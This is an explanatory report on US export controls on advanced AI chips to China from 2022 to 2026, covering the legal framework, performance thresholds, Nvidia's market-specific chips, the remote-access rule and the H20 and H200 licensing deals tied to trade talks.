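# US Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips to China

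## What are the chip controls, and why are they called techno-nationalist?

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the memory those chips need, and the machines that make both. These restrictions are export controls, which are legal rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without government permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The current rules date from October 2022, and the government has revised them several times since, under two presidents. Officials defend the controls as national security policy. Many scholars and critics call them techno-nationalist, meaning that the controls serve the wider aim of keeping the United States ahead of China in technology generally.

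### Chips, and the few firms that make them

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Most of this work is independent multiplications and additions, so a processor that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than one that does them one at a time. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are built for this parallel arithmetic. Each new manufacturing process fits more transistors (the switches that do the computing) into the same area and uses less electricity per operation. A developer with older chips can partly compensate by buying more of them, but they will use more power and be harder to coordinate. AI chips also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers right beside the processor, because a fast processor sits idle when data arrives slowly.

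Very few companies can do any of this. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading AI chips but owns no factory for them, so the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), TSMC produced well over 85% of the world's most advanced chips in 2022. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on silicon. Those machines are partly American. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) points out that ASML assembles its lithography systems in the Netherlands from subsystems that come from California and Connecticut. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM.

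CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that the United States and a handful of democratic allies can refuse to sell advanced chips and many of the things needed to make them, because they are the only producers. A buyer they turn away has no other supplier, at least until it develops its own.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* (2023) section, the President controls exports, re-exports and transfers of items within US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. Congress left the details to the executive branch, and Bradford and colleagues judge that the main limits on the executive's discretion are political rather than legal. This discretion is one reason the rules can change so often.

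Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders H100 chips. Nvidia designed the H100 in California, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan and packages it there with Korean memory. The chips could go from Taiwan to Shanghai without entering the United States, so the controls need a legal basis for applying US law to the sale.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Every advanced chip factory uses some American tools. A former BIS official whom Bradford and colleagues quote says that a single US tool among a hundred foreign ones "taints any wafer moving across the line." But the rule applies only if the product also fits a description in the regulations and is going to a destination or buyer that they specify. The official therefore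 goes too far in saying that the rule put all the world's chips under American law, since an ordinary TSMC chip for a German carmaker needs no permission from Washington.

Nvidia next classifies the H100 by comparing its specifications with the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of goods and technologies that may need permission to export. The list has had an entry for chips this powerful since October 2022, so a sale to China needs a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular export. The seller must also check the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which specified exports need a license. Sales to a listed company can require a license even for goods that unlisted companies in the same country can buy without one. The seller must also check what the chips will be used for, because some uses, including military ones, trigger their own requirements.

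Nvidia then applies, and BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. BIS reviews the application under a policy already set out in the rules. "Presumption of denial" means that BIS refuses unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case. "Case-by-case review" means that BIS has no default answer. For the seller, this policy matters more than the license requirement itself, because the same requirement works as a ban under a presumption of denial but can let thousands of chips through under case-by-case review. The policy can change from one to the other without any change to the statute, the chip or the buyer.

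If BIS approves the sale, it can attach conditions on who uses the chips and where. The controls also continue to apply after the sale, so a dealer in Malaysia who buys H100s legally still needs a license to resell them to a buyer in Shanghai.

### From the Cold War to the Nvidia letters

The United States used export controls against the Soviet bloc long before it restricted AI chip sales to China. American officials recognised early that a control fails if the customer can buy the same thing elsewhere. According to the National Academies, the United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) in 1949 to run a common embargo. In the 1960s the policy narrowed to focus on goods that could add to another country's military potential.

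In *Public Law 96-72* (1979), Congress allowed controls only to the extent necessary to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to the military potential of other countries, or to serve foreign policy. The policy statement of the 2018 Act, now in the U.S. Code, repeats this almost word for word. A later paragraph adds that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. So people who want the controls confined to military matters and people who want them to protect a national lead can both cite the statute.

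Park writes in *The Review Article on Technonationalism* that the campaign against Chinese technology firms began with ZTE and Huawei in 2018. That April, the Commerce Department cut off the supply of American parts to ZTE, a telecommunications equipment maker, because the company had broken a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE was soon close to bankruptcy. President Trump then reversed course during trade talks with Beijing, and ZTE regained its suppliers in exchange for a $1 billion fine and $400 million in escrow. The episode showed that losing American chips could cripple a large Chinese company, and that a president might give up the penalty in a negotiation.

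BIS added Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, to the Entity List in May 2019, but the rules still largely didn't cover the phone processors that Huawei designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS amended the foreign direct product rule so that chips made to Huawei's designs needed a license if the factory used American equipment. In August it extended the requirement to chips for Huawei that other companies had designed. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and ended deliveries in September. The 2022 controls apply the same kind of rule to all of China.

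The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, had meanwhile closed another route. Under American pressure it declined in 2019 to renew a license for shipping an EUV machine to China. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that the loss of these machines should in principle stop China from producing chips at the two- and three-nanometre nodes. (A node is a generation of manufacturing process. The lengths in the names are by now trade labels.)

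In late August 2022, the US government sent letters to Nvidia and AMD, Nvidia's nearest American competitor in AI chips, telling them they would need licenses to sell their most powerful AI chips to China or Russia. The requirement covered Nvidia's A100 and forthcoming H100, and AMD's MI250. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk that the chips would be put to military use or diverted to military users.

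### What techno-nationalism means

Robert Reich, an American political economist who later became labor secretary, brought the term "techno-nationalism" into use in a 1987 article, when the rival was Japan, not China. Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics company, had arranged to buy Fairchild, an American chipmaker that supplied the US military. According to Park, the defense secretary, the commerce secretary and the CIA asked the White House to block the purchase on national security grounds, and Fairchild called off the sale under that pressure. Officials worried about depending on Japanese chips for military equipment, but they also believed that Japan was overtaking the United States in technology, and it is hard to say which worry mattered more.

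*Techno-Nationalism* (2024), a chapter in a book on economic nationalism, traces the idea to Friedrich List, the nineteenth-century German economist who wanted states to cultivate their "productive power", and to the Japanese governments that took up this aim late in that century. Park credits Richard Samuels with the first proper concept of techno-nationalism. Samuels described the Japanese version as a belief that technology is fundamental to national security, so a country must make foreign technologies its own, spread them through the economy and nurture new ones.

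Later writers keep this core and add a rival. Capri (2022), in *TECHNO-Nationalism*, links a nation's security, economic competitiveness and social stability to the technological prowess of its institutions and enterprises. The international business scholar Yadong Luo (2022), in *Illusions of Techno-Nationalism*, stresses state intervention in cross-border exchanges of technology and doubts that it delivers what its supporters expect. Li, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Techno-nationalism and cross-border acquisitions in an age of geopolitical rivalry*, define the geopolitical variety as the use of technology policies to develop or maintain geopolitical advantage. These definitions share the idea that a nation's security and prosperity depend on its own technological strength, so the state should build that strength and may withhold it from rivals.

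*The Rise of Techno-Nationalism*, a critical paper from New America, another Washington think tank, uses a stricter definition. It gives American techno-nationalism two tenets: that competition with China is zero-sum and depends on technological superiority, and that national security outranks other interests, such as free trade, competitive markets and civil rights. The paper places the chip controls within a broader attempt to slow China's pursuit of technological supremacy. Bradford and colleagues prefer the term "tech war" and do not define techno-nationalism, but they attribute to governments in Washington and Beijing the belief that whoever controls technology will also control geopolitical power, which is close to the first tenet.

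Scholars now apply the label freely. *Managing technological sovereignty*, a March 2026 review of research on chip policy, reports that empirical studies since 2018 overwhelmingly identify techno-nationalism as the main driver of national strategies. This finding shows how academics classify policies, but it is only weak evidence of what officials intended. Capri's definition is also so broad that nearly any government with a chip policy meets it, including China's. The term can help explain the American controls only if it excludes some policies that Washington might have chosen instead.

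### Sullivan's speech, and three ways to read the controls

The strongest early evidence for the label came from the White House. On 16 September 2022, between the letters to Nvidia and AMD and the October rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech on technology strategy. He said the United States had until then used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Summit*). Under that approach, when American firms move on to a new generation of chips, an older one becomes safe to sell, and the gap stays about the same. Sullivan abandoned this for advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." If the aim is the largest possible lead, a better American chip is no reason to release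 the previous one.

Sullivan based this on the "foundational nature" of chips and named no weapon. His speech presented the controls and $52 billion of support for American chipmaking as two parts of one strategy. He also made a military argument, saying that controls on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment and that such measures could degrade an adversary's capabilities on the battlefield. But he also called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative. If leadership itself counts as security, an official who cites "national security" could be worried about either Chinese weapons or Chinese success. What the government restricts, and what it will accept in exchange for relaxing a restriction, is better evidence of its motive.

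One reading is that the controls are meant to deny China military uses of the chips. This fits the old statutory formula, the letters of August 2022 and the Biden administration's slogan of a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning severe restrictions on a few technologies. If this reading is right, the controls should be narrow and follow military need, and Washington should not allow sales in return for payment, since payment doesn't make a chip less dangerous. One objection is that weapons mostly run on old chips. Bradford and colleagues note that the latest US stealth fighter still uses ninety-nanometre parts, a technology some twenty years old. Defenders of this reading can answer that the danger lies in AI, code-breaking and weapons design, which do need the newest processors. They can also say that an H100 works equally well in a shopping company and an army laboratory, so Washington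 may have to refuse both. Broad controls are therefore compatible with a military motive, though refusing a civilian buyer whose use of the chips Washington could reliably verify would be much harder to reconcile with one.

If the aim is instead to preserve a national lead, the controls target civilian uses too, because a stronger Chinese AI industry is itself the problem. A policy with this aim would restrict chipmaking equipment as well as chips, so that China could not catch up on its own, and would include subsidies at home. Officials have come close to describing the policy this way. BIS told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that its controls and the chip subsidies together protect national security "while promoting U.S. leadership in semiconductors." *Export Control Loopholes* (McGuire 2025), testimony to Congress by a former official who helped develop these policies, calls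 the controls critical to maintaining American leadership in AI.

People who want the United States to keep a lead over China in AI can still disagree about whether to sell it chips. Some would withhold every useful chip, while others would sell weaker ones to earn money for American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. The Biden administration's policy drew on both approaches. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists among the policy's aims choking off China's access to advanced AI chips, but also continuing to sell less advanced ones to limit the loss to US industry. A licensed sale therefore does not prove that Washington has given up on a lead.

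On the third reading, the controls are bargaining material, which a president can exchange for revenue or for concessions on other issues. ZTE is the precedent, and the revenue shares that the second Trump administration later sought on chip sales to China are the obvious candidate for a repeat. If this reading is right, the timing of restrictions should follow trade negotiations, and restrictions should loosen when the government is offered enough in return, with no new assessment of what the chips can do in Chinese hands. But a control can be useful in a negotiation without having been adopted for that purpose. Lobbying also makes the reading harder to test, because a rule relaxed after Nvidia objected looks, from outside, much like one relaxed in a deal with Beijing. Bradford and colleagues count pressure from powerful companies among the main constraints on American chip policy.

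## What did the rules from 2022 to 2026 restrict?

BIS published five major rules on AI chips between October 2022 and November 2026. The first covered only the fastest chips bound for China. Nvidia and its Chinese customers found legal ways around it, and BIS wrote much of the later rules to close these loopholes. The rules now also cover slower chips, the memory that goes into them, and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

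### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

Under the rule that BIS announced on 7 October 2022, a seller needed a license to send a chip to China if the chip met two tests together, one for computing power and one for the speed of its links to other chips. BIS later named its measure of computing power total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

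TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-accumulate consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's published speeds already count both, so TPP for its chips is the published speed times the bit length. Bit length matters because a chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The A100, for example, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the rules use the highest value.

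The threshold was 4,800, so the A100 was just over it. The other test was a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so slow links leave fast processors idle. The A100's links ran at exactly 600 GB/s, so it met both tests. BIS reviewed applications to sell it to China under a presumption of denial.

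Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same TPP of 4,992 but links of only 400 GB/s. A chip needed a license only if it met both tests, so the A800 didn't need one. Nvidia adapted the H100 in the same way to make the H800, and also cut its performance on 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific computing than for AI. Training was still possible with slower links, but harder. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s and used software techniques to make up for the lost bandwidth.

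The same rule aimed to stop China from making such chips itself. BIS added certain deposition machines, which lay down the thin films that make up a chip, to the Commerce Control List. Exporters also needed a license for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if they knew it would help make chips at an advanced Chinese plant. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out which plants counted as advanced:

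- those making logic chips with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- those making DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less
- those making NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would consider plants owned by multinationals case by case.

Chipmaking machines need expert servicing, so BIS also restricted who could provide it. "US persons" now needed a license to supply or service equipment for advanced chip plants in China, even if the equipment itself was outside US jurisdiction. The law firm Covington explains that the term includes American companies, as well as citizens and green-card holders wherever they live. An American engineer in Shanghai, for example, could no longer repair a wholly foreign machine at an advanced plant without a license.

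BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives mostly military reasons for the rules: nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, signals intelligence and electronic warfare. It also cites surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS justified covering the whole country by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian and defense industries, which makes it hard to tell who will end up using a product. The case that the rules had a military purpose depends on this argument. But BIS also wrote that China's ability to make these chips at home would be contrary to American interests, and it cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It tied both points to weapons, though they would support an argument for preserving a US lead equally well.

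### October 2023: computing power per square millimetre

A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test. From 17 November 2023, a TPP of 4,800 was enough to trigger the license requirement, which then covered both the A800 and the H800.

With TPP as the only test, Nvidia could have designed smaller chips, each under 4,800, and sold more of them. *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, describes a second new measure, performance density, as a way to prevent this. Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's die (the piece of silicon that carries its circuits). The A100's die measures 826 mm², so its density is about 6.0. Half an A100 would have a TPP of only 2,496 but the same density.

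Summaries of the 2023 rule by Mondaq and Export Compliance Daily give the thresholds. The rule covered a data center chip that met any one of these descriptions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more
- TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800, and density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92

The half-sized A100 meets the second description. BIS created an exception that let exporters ship chips meeting only the third or fourth description if they notified BIS in advance and it did not object. BIS extended the rules to less powerful chips because it considered those below the 2022 limits "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications."

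Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its die is about 814 mm², which gives a density of 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. The H20's TPP is far below the threshold in the first description, and its density is far below the one in the second. The third description starts at a TPP of 2,400, which is 32 above the H20's. The H20's TPP is high enough for the fourth, but its density is below the required 3.2. The chip therefore needed no license under these thresholds, and Nvidia very likely chose its TPP with them in mind.

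| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Density | License for China under 2022 tests? | Under 2023 tests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 has the H100's full link speed because BIS had stopped measuring it. TPP and density don't measure memory either, though Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that memory size and bandwidth are particularly relevant to AI.

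Nvidia's B300, the most powerful chip available in the United States, has 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip that Nvidia could sell to China under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times the TPP of the best it could sell under the later, tighter limits. (The source of these figures attributes the tighter limits to the January 2025 rule, but BIS set them in October 2023.) Moving from the H800 to the H20 accounts for a factor of about 6.7 in the larger gap. The remaining factor of 3.54 comes from Nvidia's progress since the H100, because BIS wrote the limits as fixed numbers and did not raise them as American chips improved, in line with Sullivan's rejection of the "sliding scale".

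According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the 2023 rule also extended the license requirement for chips beyond China and Macau to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, although most applications for those countries would face a presumption of approval. A firm headquartered in China could no longer buy the chips freely through a subsidiary in another country, such as Singapore. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS wanted to stop such firms from setting up servers abroad to train their models. But a Chinese firm could still rent the same chips from a Singaporean owner.

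### December 2024: memory and machines

Chinese companies could also design their own AI chips, as Huawei did, and import the HBM for them. On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM sold separately. The test is again based on density, and a memory stack needs a license if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre of area. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that this generally leaves HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, free to export and restricts everything newer. The control does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor. Samsung therefore needed a license to send a modern memory stack to Huawei, while Nvidia could keep selling China the H20 with such stacks attached.

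At the same time, BIS added about 140 entries to the Entity List, mostly Chinese toolmakers, chip plants and investment companies, and controlled more kinds of chipmaking equipment. An American company could still have supplied such equipment from a factory in Malaysia, so BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules. One covered specified equipment made anywhere with American technology and bound for China, and the other covered a wider range of goods going to particular plants on the Entity List. BIS said the two rules were meant "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips.

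Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers of chipmaking machines, were exempt from the new foreign direct product rule for equipment. Both governments had introduced their own controls in 2023. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt. The exemptions spared the United States a confrontation with the two governments whose cooperation it needed most, but they also let those governments decide how strict the controls on Dutch and Japanese machines would be.

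### January 2025: licenses for the whole world

By the end of the Biden administration, the rules' main weakness was that they did not require licenses for exports to some countries. A dealer in one of those countries could buy chips legally and smuggle them to China, or a data center there could rent them to a Chinese company. In its last week in office, the administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide, with looser requirements for some countries.

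The United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, would have had almost unrestricted access. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo would have remained under a presumption of denial. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, would have faced a cap of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders would not have counted towards the cap. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* puts the limit for small orders at 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. Data center operators that met security conditions could have applied for approval to build beyond the caps.

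BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights benefits from the chips used to train it without having to own them. The control covered only the most advanced models whose developers kept the weights private.

The case for the rule was that Washington could not inspect every buyer in a hundred countries, but could limit how many chips each country received and so how many could be diverted to China. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving large clusters of chips to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The rule would also have kept most of the world's AI computing in the United States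 and a few allied countries. Keeping chips from the Chinese military doesn't obviously require limiting how many chips Switzerland could receive, unless diversion through such countries was a serious risk.

Chip companies shared the goal of the rule's supporters, which was to keep the United States ahead in AI, but objected that customers who could not get American chips would eventually buy Chinese ones. Allies objected to how the rule ranked countries. Hogan Lovells's list of favored destinations includes only ten of the European Union's 27 members, even though all 27 belong to a single market.

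Exporters were to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. That month, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, complaining among other things that the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied, since some parts restated earlier guidance.

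### November 2026: chips that Chinese companies rent

In January 2026, BIS loosened one important control by moving Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for China. Chinese companies could also still rent computing power. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use thousands of H100s in Malaysia without anyone needing a license, as long as someone else owned them.

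The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the renting of computing power by controlling the chips, without reclassifying renting as an export. A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that will supply "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China. The same applies if the customer is headquartered in another country under a US arms embargo, or is a foreign subsidiary of any of these companies. If a data center takes on such a customer after buying its chips, the owner or operator needs the license. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban rental outright.

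"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H200, like an H100, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s, or a little over 200 B300s. That is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary foreign buyer import each year as a small order. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing among several of their own sites, since linked data centers count as one. On its face, though, the rule does not combine what a customer rents from separate operators whose data centers are not linked. A Chinese developer could perhaps rent 700 H200s from each of several companies, though it would struggle to train a single large model across them.

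BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, because it sees no comparable threat in them. The exemption benefits Chinese shopping and video companies that rent chips abroad. Its limits are hard to enforce because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and an operator may struggle to tell which its customer is doing.

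A second part of the rule deals with smuggling. Sellers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the risk of diversion is higher than normal, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian or European competitor needs one. There is a security argument for this distinction, because Washington can supervise an American parent more easily than a foreign one. The distinction also gives American companies an advantage in some of the fastest-growing data center markets, so a techno-nationalist would support it too.

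The rule also makes it harder for chip designers from restricted countries to use foreign factories. In January 2025, BIS told factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives designers from those countries fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

BIS did not write the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The administration's official documents now use "super intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence".) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule's authorship is weak evidence of its motive. The Treasury's involvement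 might suggest that bargaining played a part, since the Treasury Secretary led the 2025 trade talks with Beijing, but the rule tightened the controls.

As of early December 2026, the rule is in force, but parts of it could still change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions."

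## Why did Washington block, then license, Nvidia's H20 and H200?

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 thresholds and sold it in China for more than a year without a license. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped those sales, and three months later it promised to allow them again. In December it agreed to license the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing power. Neither chip had changed in the meantime. The reversal stemmed in part from trade talks with Beijing and a dispute within Washington over whether selling chips to China strengthens or weakens the American lead.

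### A weak chip with fast memory

The H20 has far less computing power than the H100, but its memory is larger and faster.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 80 | 3,350 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 141 | 4,800 |

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does a fairly small amount of arithmetic with them. Suppose a model has 70 billion 8-bit weights, or 70 gigabytes. The H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read them but less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. Its processor is idle nearly all the time, so a faster one would hardly help. The H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read the same weights. The H20 is therefore faster for a single user, producing at most 57 tokens a second, compared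 with at most 48 for the H100.

Operators usually serve many users at once, so each reading of the model's weights can be shared among all of them, and computing power matters more. But the chip also stores intermediate results for each user's text and must reread them for every new token. Reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before they answer, produce more tokens and accumulate more of these results, so they benefit most from fast memory. Training, by contrast, depends far more on raw computing power, where the H20 is well behind.

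Demand for the H20 jumped in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a reasoning model nearly as good as the best American ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's models, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank.

### The H20, April to November 2025

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. According to the company's filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which the 2023 thresholds measured. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for that quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. (Brookings gives $5.5 billion, which was the company's first estimate.)

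Days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers became "addicted" to American technology. In August Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed AI chip sales to China. He said he had first asked for 20%.

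Lawyers objected to the payment because the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging a fee for considering a license application. Defenders could reply that the companies had agreed to pay and that a chip shipped from Taiwan to China is not exported from an American state, though the second reply addresses only the constitutional objection. No court settled the dispute, since the companies best placed to sue had accepted the deal. At the end of August, Nvidia reported that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment.

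Beijing, meanwhile, discouraged purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied that it did. The regulator's worry had some basis, since it cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, but it was also a convenient reason to favor Chinese suppliers. Officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark had offended senior leaders.

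Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that large orders "never materialized", blaming geopolitics and Chinese competition, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*. Brookings writes that Nvidia never sold any H20s after the reversal, but *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's annual report, lists about $60 million in sales under the August licenses. The government's full 15% share of those sales would have been about $9 million.

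### China's leverage: rare earths

Lutnick gave another reason for the July reversal, saying the administration had made the H20 part of a trade deal over magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the chip a "negotiating chip" in the talks, although he had told Congress in June that the administration was not trading chips for rare earths.

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into magnets that keep their strength at high temperatures. Car motors, fighter jets and missiles need these magnets. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the magnets. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, Beijing began to require export licenses for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Beijing issued licenses slowly, and in May a magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago plant for a week. New mines and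 refineries take years to build, so American manufacturers had no quick substitute, much like a Chinese AI company that can't buy Nvidia's chips.

The two governments agreed to a truce in Geneva in May, then accused each other of breaking it. Washington then restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Beijing agreed in London to speed up rare-earth licenses, and Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July. Within two weeks of lifting them, it promised to license H20 sales.

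A second round began that autumn. On 29 September BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which brought thousands more Chinese firms under them. On 9 October Beijing announced controls on five more rare earths and, in its own version of the foreign direct product rule, on foreign-made goods with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content by value. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. When he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, China agreed to suspend its new controls and the United States its ownership rule, each for a year. Washington did trade a security measure for minerals this time, because BIS had presented the ownership rule as a way to stop listed companies from evading national security controls.

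### The H200 and the 25% tariff

Trump said that at the summit he and Xi had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not of Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation at the time. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, from the older Hopper generation, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

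BIS put this into effect in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 falls well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies, and Blackwell data center chips are too powerful. An exporter also had to meet several conditions:

- The total computing power of a chip model shipped to China could not exceed half of what the company had sold of that model to American customers.
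- The sales could not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China.
- The buyer had to screen its users, and the chips could not go to military users or uses.

The first two conditions protect American companies' supply and their lead in computing power, while the last is aimed at military use. The testing requirement also solved a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so testing it in the United States means importing it first, which let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers, so it would have to bear the cost itself.

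The ceiling also brought back something close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected in 2022. By autumn 2026 Nvidia was shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so the H200 was two generations behind.

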